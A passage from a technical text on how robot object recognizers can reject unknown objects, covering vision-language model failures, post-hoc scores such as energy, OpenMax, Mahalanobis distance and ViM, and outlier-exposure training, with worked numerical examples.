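Suppose the frother's picture has similarities of 0.27 to "flashlight", 0.22 to "marker" and 0.15 to "mug". To get a confidence, the software typically divides the similarities by a small constant, here 0.01, and applies softmax. The logits are then 27, 22 and 15, and "flashlight" gets a confidence of 0.993, although its similarity is far below 1. If someone adds the query "milk frother" and its similarity is 0.31, it becomes the top label with a confidence of 0.98. Adding a query takes less work than any other way of extending the label set, because it requires no new pictures or retraining.

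A vision-language model can name an object correctly only if someone has thought to include the right word in its queries. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, point out that a finite list of queries brings back the closed-set assumption. The training pictures may have included many milk frothers, but a model given the queries "flashlight", "marker" and "mug" can only return one of those three. An object is therefore unknown to such a model if it is missing from the queries, even if it was common in the training pictures.

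To measure the error, Miller and colleagues ran each model twice on every test picture. The first time, the queries included all the dataset's categories, and the researchers kept the correct answers. The second time, they removed the categories the picture contained from the queries, so every answer had to be wrong. They tested six classifiers (CLIP, ALIGN, CoCa, ImageBind, SigLIP and LanguageBind) on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and seven detectors (OVR-CNN, ViLD, OV-DETR, RegionCLIP, Detic, VLDet and CORA) on 4,952 everyday scenes from COCO, which has 80.

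Their main measure is precision at 95% recall. They set the threshold so that 95% of the correct answers from the first run pass, then calculate the share of all passing answers that are correct. With each classifier's better scores, this precision was between 46.2% and 58.4%, so about half of the accepted labels were wrong. The figures imply that about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong answers (69%) passed for CLIP, and about 53% for LanguageBind, the best of the six classifiers. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted labels correct rejected at least 88% of the correct ones.

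The "every second label" figure depends on the design of the test, which shows each picture once as a known object and once as an unknown one. In a flat with 100 correctly named known objects and 40 unknown ones, CLIP's rates would let through 95 of the known objects and about 27 of the unknown ones, for a precision of about 78%. The test is also demanding because ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, so removing one breed from the list leaves similar breeds as plausible wrong answers. A photograph may also contain a second, unlabelled object that one of the remaining queries names correctly, which the test would count as an error. These effects don't change the conclusion much, since 69% is far too high for a robot even after a generous allowance for them.

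The softmax score worked better than the raw cosine similarity, even though softmax discards the information that nothing on the list fits well. CLIP's AUROC was 0.80 with softmax and 0.72 with cosine. In these models, the best query's lead over the others seems to be more informative than its similarity score.

Detectors made a different kind of error from classifiers, which tend to call the frother a flashlight with great confidence. A detector tends to give real flashlights such low scores that no threshold separates them from frothers. Most of the seven detectors already had a built-in negative query, a vector that stands for "background" or "none of these", and they still drew between 23 and 300 wrongly labelled boxes per picture on average. Most of these boxes had low scores, and a working robot would discard many of them, but Miller and colleagues set no minimum score. Many correct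 boxes had low scores too. A threshold that kept 95% of the correct boxes also let in so many wrong ones that precision fell to between 5.9% and 21.9%. With a threshold that made 95% of the remaining boxes correct, even the best detector lost more than half of its correct boxes.

### Adding more words

Miller and colleagues tried to address the problem of missing words by adding names to the 1,000 ImageNet queries. They took these from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and chose things related, but not closely related, to the original categories. As the list grew, the classifiers became worse both at naming known objects and at separating them from unknown ones.

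A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a recognizer accepts any word whose similarity passes a fixed level, and each unrelated word has a 0.1% chance of passing for a given unknown object. With 51 unrelated words, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999⁵¹, or 5%. With 1,000 words it is 63%. Real similarities are not independent, so the true increase would be slower. Adding words also makes errors on known objects more likely, since each new word might score higher than the right one.

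The experiment somewhat understates the benefit of long lists, because the added words presumably named few of the objects in the test pictures. In a home, adding "milk frother" to the list makes the frother a known object. Still, only the objects that someone has named benefit, while the extra competition between categories affects every object the robot looks at.

Miller and colleagues also tried adding queries that mean nothing, so that unknown objects would have somewhere else to go. Some of these negative queries were random strings such as "braxl", and others were random vectors resembling those of the real queries. This is a category for everything else that requires no pictures at all. The results for three of the classifiers show how differently the models responded:

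| Classifier | Negative queries | Accuracy on known objects | Wrong labels accepted before any threshold | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 62.1% | 50,000 | 46.2% |
| CLIP | 2,500 random words | 57.3% | 35,092 | 49.8% |
| ImageBind | none | 76.8% | 50,000 | 52.8% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 random words | 68.4% | 22,872 | 66.1% |
| SigLIP | none | 75.7% | 50,000 | 52.1% |
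| SigLIP | 2,500 random vectors | 21.1% | 2,258 | 83.9% |

With ImageBind, adding random words removed more than half of the errors, including confident ones, but the model also assigned more than 4,000 pictures of known objects to those words. With CLIP, random words mostly removed low-confidence errors that a threshold would have caught anyway. SigLIP with random vectors rejected nearly everything.

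The results varied just as much between detectors. Adding a hundred random words cut OV-DETR's errors from 1,485,600 to 239,118 and modestly reduced its ordinary performance, but it lowered ViLD's precision at 95% recall. A hundred random vectors removed all of Detic's errors but left only 371 of its 14,670 correct detections. Miller and colleagues found no clear pattern in the detectors' designs that would explain these differences, so a designer can't predict the result for a given detector and would have to test it.

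### Results from 2026

These models are now old, and researchers have since trained detectors to reject what the queries leave out. In *OOVDet*, Su, Huang and Chen (2026) start from RegionCLIP, one of the seven detectors above, and add a single trained category for everything "out of vocabulary", meaning outside the list of queries. They have no pictures of unknown objects, so they make stand-ins. For text, they collect many phrasings of each known category, model the resulting vectors as a normal distribution, and use an unlikely point at its edge as the vector for the new category. For images, they pick the three candidate regions the network is least certain about and train it to label them unknown. They also add a penalty when the features of these regions are too close to those of known objects.

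In a test with 15 known and 5 unknown categories, OOVDet reported 56.4% of the unknown objects as unknown, compared with 45.1% for RegionCLIP and 47.7% for the best of the other methods. In a larger test with 40 known and 40 unknown categories, it reported only 27.6%, compared with 16.8% for RegionCLIP. The number of unknown objects given a known label fell by about half in the larger test, from 8,252 to 4,222. This is progress on the error the design targets, but OOVDet still failed to report nearly three quarters of the unknown objects in that test, and both tests used general photographs instead of a robot's views of cluttered rooms.

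The outcome also depends heavily on the stand-ins. When Su and colleagues used five uncertain regions instead of three, the detector reported 71.7% of the unknown objects in the smaller test, and with ten regions it reported 53.6%. One setting controls how far a known object's influence extends in the feature space, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.3 reduced the share of unknown objects reported from 56.4% to 0.3%. They compared these settings on the same test they used for their main results. A designer preparing a robot for a home has no labelled collection of that home's unknown objects to use for tuning these settings.

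Other recent detectors need no queries. YOLOE, a fast detector from 2025, has a "prompt-free" mode that chooses labels from a built-in vocabulary of 4,585 tags, so the list is still finite, but the user no longer writes it. Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Identifying the Unknown*, ran YOLOE as a baseline for their own detector on pictures from a humanoid robot that looks down at a table. On 48 unusual objects, such as a karabiner and an audio amplifier, the better of two YOLOE versions found and correctly named 14.2%, and it produced many false detections with high confidence.

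The length of the vocabulary can't be the only cause. On a second set of pictures with 17 more ordinary categories, the same version of YOLOE had an average precision of 23.7%. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. When Allgeuer and colleagues gave the detector the list of the 17 correct names, it scored 22.5%. The objects were small in the picture and distorted by the lens, so the detector had trouble with the known ones as well.

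A long vocabulary can also produce stranger errors than a short one. Hsu and Chaudhari (2025), in *Asset-Centric Metric-Semantic Maps of Indoor Environments*, ran YOLOE without queries on a four-legged robot in an office, a hallway and a lounge, and the detector typically labelled a couch "church bench". They added a rule that changes this label to "chair". A designer can write such rules for recurring errors, but only after noticing them. The detector also missed tables, even when Hsu and Chaudhari gave it the queries "table" and "desk", partly because the robot is low and mostly sees the legs.

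*A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026) reports milder errors. Its system, running on a robot in a laboratory, found 35 of 44 inventoried objects. In an office, the system's descriptions became vaguer, and it called a leather armchair a "dark chair". It also sometimes mapped one object several times, but it rarely reported objects that weren't there. A robot with a gripper is better off with a vague description than a false one.

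The most encouraging results come from a slightly different task, in which the robot searches its stored pictures for a named object. If someone asks for the flashlight in a flat that has none, and the robot returns a picture of the frother, that is a false acceptance for that query. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) put 100 queries to each of eight recorded apartments, and 30% of the queries named things that weren't there. A language model that chose among captions of the pictures correctly rejected only about 9% of these queries. They then gave the decision to SAM 3, a recent word-queried model that estimates whether the named thing is in the picture before locating it. Correct rejections rose to 92.5%, but the share of present objects that the system found fell from 76.8% to 63.8%.

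SAM 3 processed only five candidate pictures per query in that setup. When it processed every stored picture, correct rejections fell to 67.6%, because each additional picture was another chance for a false match. Adding queries also adds chances for a false match. At an error rate of 7.5%, a robot that searches a flat for 50 absent things would report finding about four of them.

Miller and colleagues' percentages no longer describe the best available models, but their finding still holds in 2026. A recognizer that has to choose from a list, even one of 4,585 tags, gives some unlisted objects a listed name, and the largest improvement came from checking whether the named thing is there at all. A designer might therefore choose categories by how much harm an error would do, rather than try to list everything. A home robot's list can omit "church bench" but should include "cat", even if the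 robot will never have to fetch one, because recognizing a cat gives the robot a chance to stop its gripper.

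## Computing a rejection score from a network already trained

A designer can make a trained recognizer report "unknown" without changing its weights by adding software that computes a rejection score from numbers the network already produces. Yang and colleagues consider such methods more practical than those that need retraining, because they can be added to an existing network and work with many network designs.

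The methods differ mainly in which numbers they compute the score from. A recognizer like the tabletop one loses information when it turns its features, perhaps 512 of them, into 51 logits, and again when it turns the logits into probabilities. Wang, Li and colleagues point out in *ViM* (2022) that the logits omit differences in the features that no category's weights respond to, and that the probabilities omit the overall size of the logits. A score computed from the features can use all the information the probabilities lack, but may ignore what the final layer has learned about telling the categories apart.

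### Confidence, maximum logit and energy

The recognizer already computes the confidence, so the robot only has to store the threshold. Thresholding the confidence fails to reject unknown objects for which one logit is much larger than the others, like the cat, and wrongly rejects ambiguous known objects, like the plush slipper seen from above.

Two other scores keep the size of the logits. The maximum logit is simply the largest *z*ₖ, taken before softmax. The energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement for the confidence, combines all the logits:

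*E*(*x*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Familiar objects should have low energy. Software usually flips the sign, so that a high negative energy means "familiar". The sum is the denominator of the softmax formula, so the only extra work is a logarithm. The three scores behave as follows in the recognizer for cushions, shoes and mugs (all logits invented):

| Logits for cushion, shoe, mug | Confidence | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
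|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 3 (the curled-up cat) | 0.991 | 9 | 9.01 |
| 18, 13, 12 | 0.991 | 18 | 18.01 |
| 6, 4, 3 (the half-covered cushion) | 0.84 | 6 | 6.17 |
| 8.5, 8.5, 8.5 | 0.33 | 8.5 | 9.60 |

The first two rows have the same gaps between logits and therefore the same confidence, but their energies differ by 9. Liu and colleagues explain this by showing that the logarithm of the confidence equals the largest logit minus the negative energy. For the cat, that is 9 − 9.009 = −0.009, which gives a confidence of exp(−0.009) = 0.991. The largest logit and the negative energy both tend to be higher for known objects, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what separates known from unknown objects.

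"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives an example from a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The network's confidence was 1.0 for a picture from a known category and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, so a threshold of 9 would easily separate the two.

Maximum logit and energy usually rank objects similarly. The negative energy is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log *K*, where *K* is the number of categories. This limit is 1.10 for three categories and 3.93 for 51. The excess is greatest when all the logits are equal, which is why the object in the last row of the table scores better than the cat on energy but not on maximum logit. An object that fits every category moderately well can therefore get a good energy score, even though its confidence of 0.33 would mark it as unfamiliar.

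The higher logits of known objects are more likely a by-product of familiar features that respond strongly than a direct result of the training loss. Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of known objects overall, and they describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the pictures. But the loss, like the confidence, depends only on the gaps between logits, so training doesn't directly favour 18, 13 and 12 over 9, 4 and 3, and a classifier trained this way has learned no density in particular.

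In the main test by Liu and colleagues, replacing the confidence with the energy score lowered FPR95 from 51% to 33% on average over six collections of unknown pictures, but AUROC got slightly worse on two of them, house numbers and textures. Temperatures above 1 made known and unknown pictures harder to separate, so they recommend leaving the temperature at 1. The threshold is then the energy score's only setting.

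Energy fails when an unknown object produces large logits. If the cat's logits were 18, 13 and 12, its negative energy of 18.01 would make it look more familiar than most cushions. Even at 9.01, the cat ranks above the half-covered cushion, as it does on confidence and maximum logit.

### OpenMax

A network might give an unfamiliar object, such as a cat, a high logit for "cushion" but other logits that differ from those it gives cushions. OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, uses such differences to detect unknown objects. In their example, a picture of a hammerhead shark also produces fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs.

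The method needs some preparation with the training pictures:

1. The software runs them all through the network and keeps those that the network labels correctly. For each category it averages the logit vectors of the kept pictures. This average, the mean activation vector, has one entry for every category in the label set.
2. For each category *k*, it measures how far each kept picture's logit vector lies from the mean and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, 20 of them in the main experiments. (The Weibull is a standard distribution for extreme values.) The fit gives three numbers, τₖ, λₖ and κₖ.

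The fitted distribution turns a distance *d* larger than τₖ into a probability that the object is an outlier:

*F*ₖ(*d*) = 1 − exp(−((*d* − τₖ)/λₖ)^κₖ).

When the robot films a new object, the software proceeds in three steps:

1. It ranks the categories by logit and reduces the top α of them. The category at rank *i* has its logit multiplied by *w*ₖ = 1 − ((α − *i*)/α) *F*ₖ(*d*ₖ), where *d*ₖ is the object's distance from that category's mean.
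2. It adds up what it has taken away, Σₖ *z*ₖ(1 − *w*ₖ), and uses the total as the logit of a new category, "unknown".
3. It applies softmax to the enlarged list. The robot reports "unknown" if that category wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

For the cat with logits 9, 4 and 3, let α be 3. Suppose the mean activation vector for cushions is (12, 4, 3), so the cat is at a distance of 3 from it. With τ = 1, λ = 1 and κ = 1.2, the outlier probability for "cushion" is 0.90. Suppose it is 1 for "shoe" and "mug", whose means are far away. The weights are then 0.40, 0.67 and 1, the logits become 3.6, 2.7 and 3, and "unknown" receives 6.7. Softmax gives "unknown" a probability of 0.92, so the recognizer rejects the cat.

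An object with logits 18, 13 and 12 lies about 14 from the cushion mean, so OpenMax rejects it too, although the energy score would have accepted it easily. But OpenMax would also reject a real cushion with unusually large logits, and it gives the half-covered cushion, at a distance of 6, a 0.83 probability of being "unknown".

Bendale and Boult prove that the method limits open-space risk, because it accepts only logit vectors within some distance of a category's mean. The guarantee concerns logits, so the method cannot distinguish between two different objects that produce the same logits. An unknown object that closely resembles a known category tends to produce that category's whole pattern of logits.

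The OpenMax paper's own failure cases fit this. The network had a category for streetcars but none for subway trains, and OpenMax labeled a subway train a streetcar with a probability of 0.64, up from 0.52 under softmax. OpenMax also made some correct answers wrong. Softmax had classified a police van correctly, but reweighting the logits changed the label to ambulance. A *Gyromitra* mushroom, which softmax had identified with a probability of 0.9991, became "unknown". Most of the errors involved closely related categories.

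Clutter in a picture can also lead to rejection. One test photograph showed an agama, a kind of lizard, together with a jeep. OpenMax rejected "agama" for the whole picture but accepted both labels once the researchers had cropped each object into its own picture. It could likewise reject a region that contains both a mug and half a cushion.

OpenMax has more settings than the energy score: the number of distances in the fit, the number of logits to reduce, and the final threshold. Bendale and Boult suggest choosing them with training pictures plus a sample of pictures of unknown objects. Fitting to more than 20 distances rejected more unknown objects but also more known ones, and reducing more than ten logits brought almost no gain.

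### Distances between features

Other scores skip the logits and compare features directly. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) measure how far an object's features lie from the mean of the nearest category. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training features vary little. Their score is

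*M*(*x*) = maxₖ −(*f*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ),

where *f*(*x*) is the object's feature vector, *μ*ₖ is the mean feature vector of category *k* and *S* is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly the features vary and vary together. To prepare, the software runs the training pictures through the network, averages the features for each category, and computes *S* from the deviations of all pictures from their own category's mean. For a new object it computes the squared distance to every mean, and the smallest one, with a minus sign, is the score.

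An example with two features shows how *S* works. Suppose the mean for cushions is (0, 0), the features vary independently, and their variances are 4 and 0.25. The first feature might describe the outline, which varies a lot between cushions, and the second the surface, which hardly varies. An object at (1, 2) has a squared distance of 1²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16.25, and an object at (3, 0.5) has 3²/4 + 0.5²/0.25 = 3.25. The first object is closer in ordinary distance, at 2.24 against 3.04, but its surface is far outside the normal range for cushions. A threshold of 10 on the squared distance would reject the first object and accept the second, an oddly shaped cushion.

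All categories share one *S*. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that most categories have too few examples for a separate estimate. With 512 features, a covariance matrix contains 131,328 different numbers, which a few hundred pictures of mugs can't determine. The drawback of sharing *S* is that the score treats a variable category and a uniform one as equally spread out.

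The method also assumes that the features of each category form a single, roughly elliptical cloud, a multivariate normal distribution. Lee and colleagues support this by showing that if the features of every category were normal with a shared covariance, the resulting classifier would have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't follow, and they say only that the features of a softmax network "might" be distributed this way. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that the features of the individual categories were not normally distributed. Such a test can reject normality over small departures, so this result alone doesn't make the score useless.

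Scoring an object by its distance from a class's mean can fail when the class's features form separate clusters. Suppose mugs filmed from the side have features near (1, 0), and an equal number filmed from above have features near (0, 1). Their mean is about (0.5, 0.5), where there are no mugs. An unknown object with features at that mean gets a distance of zero, the best possible score.

Sun and colleagues also warn that inverting *S* can be numerically unstable. If a feature has a variance of 0.0001 in the training pictures, a deviation of 0.05 adds 25 to the squared distance. That is enough to reject a cushion because of one nearly constant feature.

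Published results for this score often include two optional additions. One changes the picture's pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, then recomputes it. The other combines scores from several layers. In a test with house numbers as the unknown objects, the distance alone rejected 54.5% of them while accepting 95% of the known pictures. Adding the pixel change raised the rejection rate to 92.3%, and using both additions raised it to 96.4%.

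The pixel change requires a backward pass through the network, to find the direction, and a second forward pass. The extra layers do not always help, and on a different network Wang and colleagues found that they lowered the average AUROC to 56%, barely above chance. A high figure for "Mahalanobis" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

With this score, a home robot can learn a new category without retraining its network. Lee and colleagues add a category by computing its mean from some example pictures and updating *S*. A household could photograph its milk frother and have the robot recognize it from then on, provided the network's existing features distinguish the frother from a flashlight.

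Sun and colleagues avoid the assumption about clouds by keeping the features of every training picture. They divide each feature vector by its length to get *z* = *f*(*x*)/|*f*(*x*)|. For a new object, the software measures the distance from its *z* to every stored one and takes the *k*-th smallest, *r*ₖ. The score is −*r*ₖ. In the example with the mugs, the unknown object at (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and its nearest mugs, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 0.77 away. If real mugs typically have neighbours within 0.1, the software rejects the object.

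Using the *k*-th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single stray or mislabelled training picture from making an unknown object look familiar. Sun and colleagues chose *k* = 50 for a network with ten categories and *k* = 200 for one with a hundred. A value of 50 would probably work badly for a category with only 30 training pictures, because the fiftieth neighbour of even an ordinary example must come from another category.

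Sun and colleagues report that the plain distance works poorly on the features of a standard classifier, and that dividing the features by their length is essential. But the division also removes information about how strongly the features were activated. Features of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so an unknown object that only faintly activates the features for "mug" may look as familiar as a mug in good light. The energy score would often reject that object, because faint features produce small logits.

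Neither distance helps when unknown and known objects have the same features. The dogs that Li and colleagues showed to a network trained on cats are one example, and the frother may well be another.

### ViM and activation clipping

If a final layer has 512 features and 51 categories, there are at least 461 independent directions in which the features can change without changing any logit. Suppose the network has a feature that responds to fur, perhaps learned by accident. If no category's weights use that feature, a cat's fur has no effect on the label, the confidence or the energy. The features still contain evidence of the fur, and virtual-logit matching (ViM), a method from Wang and colleagues, adds this kind of evidence to the logits.

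The method assumes that the features of known objects occupy only a small part of the feature space, while those of unknown objects extend outside it, an idea *In or Out?* (2023) also summarizes. To find that part, the software shifts the origin of the feature space so that the final layer has no constant terms, and collects the training features as the rows of a matrix *X*. It then computes the eigenvectors of *X*ᵀ*X*, whose eigenvalues measure how large the training features are in each direction. The *D* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal space. An object's residual, *r*, is the length of the part of its feature vector perpendicular to this space. If training features (*a*, *b*, *c*) almost always have *c* near zero and *D* = 2, an object at (2, 1, 3) has a residual of about 3.

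Residuals and logits have different scales, so the software multiplies *r* by a constant α, the average largest logit of the training pictures divided by their average residual. (This α has nothing to do with the one in OpenMax.) The product is a "virtual logit" for an additional category of unknown objects, and its softmax probability is the score:

ViM(*x*) = exp(α*r*) / (exp(α*r*) + Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)).

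A high value means "unfamiliar". Suppose the known training objects have an average largest logit of 12 and an average residual of 2, so α is 6:

| Object | Logits | Residual | Virtual logit | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cushion in full view | 12, 4, 3 | 2 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Cushion half under a blanket | 6, 4, 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.46 |
| Cat whose fur shows up in the features | 9, 4, 3 | 3 | 18 | 0.9999 |
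| Cat whose fur does not | 9, 4, 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.05 |

An ordinary cushion scores about 0.50, so the score can't be read directly as a probability, and the designer has to set the threshold using known objects. In the third row, ViM rejects the cat while keeping the half-covered cushion, which none of the scores from the outputs could do. In the fourth row, the cat looks even more familiar than the real cushion. Wang and colleagues show that their score ranks objects exactly as α*r* minus the negative energy does, so it adds little to the energy when the residual is small.

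The tests in the ViM paper showed this weakness. With one network, ViM beat the other scores on three of four collections of unknown pictures, but it came third on photographs of plant and animal species. Those photographs had the smallest residuals of the four collections, averaging 4.65, compared with 8.16 for textures. According to the paper, the method is also limited by the quality of the network's features.

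ViM's main setting is the size *D* of the principal space, which Wang and colleagues suggest making between one third and two thirds of the number of features. Results changed little over a wide range of sizes. Wang and colleagues also tried giving the residual more or less weight than α does, which could help with some collections but hardly ever with all of them.

Activation clipping, or ReAct, addresses a different cause of large logits. Salehi and colleagues describe it as truncating activations before computing another score, which is the energy by default. The software sets *c* to a high percentile of the feature values on known objects, replaces each feature *f*ᵢ of a new object with min(*f*ᵢ, *c*), reruns the final layer and computes the energy from the new logits.

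Clipping helps when an unknown object's large logit comes from one or two extreme features. Suppose a shaggy bath mat produces 1 for "rounded outline", 12 for "soft texture", 0 for "stitched seam" and 1 for "sofa behind it". If the logit for "cushion" is their sum, it is 14, more than the 12 of a cushion in full view. With *c* = 4, the texture feature is reduced to 4, the logit falls to 6, and the negative energy drops from 14.0 to 6.17 (with logits of 4 and 3 for the other two categories). The cushion's score doesn't change, because its features are 3, 4, 3 and 2. But the cat's score doesn't change either, because its features, 3, 4, 0 and 2, are also no larger than 4.

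The right percentile depends on the network. The inventors of clipping recommended the 90th, according to Wang and colleagues, who used the 99th instead. With that setting, clipping improved on plain energy for most of the six networks they tested. On RepVGG, however, it lowered the average AUROC from 76% with plain energy to 49%, slightly worse than guessing.

### Choosing among the scores

Computing requirements rule out fewer of these scores than one might expect. The counts in the table are calculated from the formulas, assuming 51 categories, 512 features, 50,000 training pictures and, for ViM, a principal space of 256 dimensions.

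| Score | What the robot stores | Numbers stored | Extra multiplications per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, maximum logit, energy | only the threshold | 1 | almost none |
| Activation clipping with energy | the clipping value | 1 | 26,000 |
| OpenMax | a mean logit vector and three Weibull numbers per category | 2,800 | 500 |
| ViM | the directions outside the principal space, the origin, α | 132,000 | 131,000 |
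| Mahalanobis | a mean feature vector per category, one matrix | 288,000 | 288,000 |
| Nearest neighbour | the features of all training pictures | 25.6 million | 25.6 million |

A recognizer typically needs hundreds of millions of multiplications to compute the features, so most of these scores add relatively little computation. Wang and colleagues say the Mahalanobis score takes a lot of computation because it needs a distance for every category. The table's figure for it is based on software that first multiplies the features once by a suitable matrix, which turns all 51 distances into ordinary Euclidean distances.

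Nearest-neighbour search is the exception, because the stored features take up about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number, and 20 objects in view would require half a billion multiplications per frame. Sun and colleagues point out that fast approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored pictures, though a small robot's processor is unlikely to match that. Storing fewer features is simpler. *Far Away in the Deep Space*, a 2022 study that applies nearest-neighbour distances to parts of street scenes, found that several ways of thinning out the stored set worked well as long as enough features remained. A robot that keeps every tenth picture needs 10 megabytes, and its designer should lower *k* in proportion, from 50 to about 5.

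Access to the network's internal values may limit the choice of score more than processing power does. A recognizer bought as a finished product may return only a label and a confidence, so the confidence is the only score available. Maximum logit and energy require the logits. OpenMax, ViM, clipping and both distances also require running a set of known pictures through the network once, and someone who downloads a trained network doesn't always have its training data.

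The pictures used to compute the statistics should resemble what the robot's camera records. Means and residuals from turntable pictures describe well-lit objects against a plain background, and a mug in a dim kitchen may lie far from all of them. After a shift as large as the one Loghmani and colleagues measured, a distance score based on turntable pictures would presumably reject many known objects. It would be better to compute the statistics from a few hundred pictures of known objects taken with the robot's own camera, and setting the threshold requires such pictures anyway.

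Each additional setting can also be chosen badly. Energy has only a threshold to set, whereas a designer who tunes OpenMax or clipping needs examples of unknown objects and may choose settings that suit only those examples. Wang and colleagues warn against choosing settings on the same pictures used to measure performance, because this inflates the result.

The remaining choice of score should depend on the kind of unknown object the robot will meet. For something like the cat, which has many features that a cushion lacks, a score computed from the features might detect it when the output scores can't, and ViM adds such a score to the energy with little extra computation. The choice matters less for near unknowns. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) found that confidence, energy, clipping and residual scores still accepted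 many of them at high confidence.

A designer can find out early which case applies by photographing a frother and a few flashlights with the robot's camera and comparing their features. If the frother's features lie well outside those of the flashlights, a distance score may reject it, or the household can add it as a new category. If the frother's features lie among those of the flashlights, no formula in this section can separate the two objects, and the network has to change.

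## Training the network to separate unknown objects

Retraining can give the frother and the flashlight different features, but nobody has pictures of a home's unknown objects in advance. Some methods train on substitutes, such as photographs from the web, random noise or unlabelled pictures. Others train only on the known objects and try to make the features within each category more similar.

### Training on outliers

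Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, take a trained classifier and train it a little longer on two sets of pictures at once. One set holds the known objects with their labels. The other holds outliers, pictures of other things, for which the network should spread its probability evenly over all *K* categories. For a known picture *x* with label *y* and an outlier *x*′, the loss is

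−log *p*ᵧ(*x*) − λ (1/*K*) Σₖ log *p*ₖ(*x*′),

where λ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues use λ = 0.5 for pictures.

If the recognizer for cushions, shoes and mugs gives a picture of a cushion logits of 9, 4 and 3, the loss is 0.009. If it gives the same logits to a picture of a cat from the outlier set, the sum multiplied by λ is 3.68, whereas equal probabilities for the three classes would reduce it to log 3, or 1.10. The same logits can't give a low loss on both pictures, so the network has to learn to detect a difference between them, perhaps the cat's fur.

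Hendrycks and colleagues measure the effect of this training with a reversed FPR95, which is the share of known pictures that the network rejects when its threshold is set to reject 95% of the unknown ones. For a network that sorts small photographs into 200 categories, this share fell from 66.3% to 14.0%. It fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for the ten kinds of animals and vehicles, but only from 62.7% to 38.5% for a hundred categories. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit because the test collections include random noise, which is easy to reject.

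The outliers in these experiments came from huge collections, one with about 22,000 categories. The researchers removed pictures that also appeared in the test data, but collections this broad presumably still contain many things similar to the test objects. This similarity isn't a problem for a household robot, because its designer can also download pictures of objects outside the network's categories, such as frothers and cats. The designer first has to remove pictures of objects the network should recognize, such as cushions and flashlights, or training will make it less confident about them.

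The variety of the outliers used in training matters more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained the ten-category network with outliers from 10 other categories, it reached 78.5% on a measure that combines the share of unknown pictures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. With 30 categories it reached 85.1%, and further categories added almost nothing. Using only 50,000 pictures from the large web collection barely reduced performance.

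Artificial outliers worked less well than real ones. The network quickly memorized what noise-distorted pictures looked like and became no better at detecting other kinds of outliers. Pictures from a generator trained to produce examples near the boundaries between categories raised the ten-category network's reversed FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%, while real outliers lowered it to 11.8%.

The outliers needn't closely resemble the unknown objects. A network for recognizing house numbers that was trained with ordinary photographs as outliers also became better at rejecting emojis. But if the outliers differ from the known pictures in some obvious way, the network can learn only that difference. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) adds that the method falls short when the known data are very diverse or the unknown cases differ from them only subtly. Both conditions apply when a tabletop recognizer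 with 51 categories encounters a frother on the counter.

Hein and colleagues' noise training requires no collected outliers, because half of each training batch consists of generated noise images. After the simple version of this training, small deliberate changes to the noise brought the network's confidence back up to 0.985 on average. Their stronger version searches, in 40 steps, for the image near each noise image that the network labels most confidently, and trains on that image instead. This reduced average confidence on the altered noise to 0.11.

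The stronger version did no better than the simple one on ordinary unlisted objects. With photographs of a hundred other categories, FPR95, again in its usual sense, stayed between 71% and 72%. Noise outliers did help where known and unknown pictures had little in common, though a home is much more like the first case. With house numbers as the known categories and animals and vehicles as the unknown ones, the stronger version cut FPR95 from 34.8% to 14.0%.

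### What outliers cost on known objects

The training seems to reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly, if at all. In the ten-category test of Hein and colleagues, the error rate was 8.87% both before and after the simple version, and 8.44% with the stronger one. With a hundred categories, it rose from 31.97% to 32.74% with the simple version and 32.24% with the stronger one. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible.

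But accuracy counts only whether the top label is right, and a robot that rejects objects also needs the confidence on known objects to stay high. Suppose the outliers include frothers that the network can't distinguish from flashlights, and that it sees equally many of each. The confidence in "flashlight" that minimizes the loss for these pictures is

*p* = (1 + λ/*K*) / (1 + λ),

which is 0.67 with λ = 0.5 and 51 categories. The top label is still "flashlight", so accuracy doesn't change at all. A threshold of 0.80, however, now rejects the real flashlights together with the frothers. Outliers that resemble known objects help only if the network can find a difference. Otherwise they turn false acceptances into false rejections.

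### An added class that wins far from the training data

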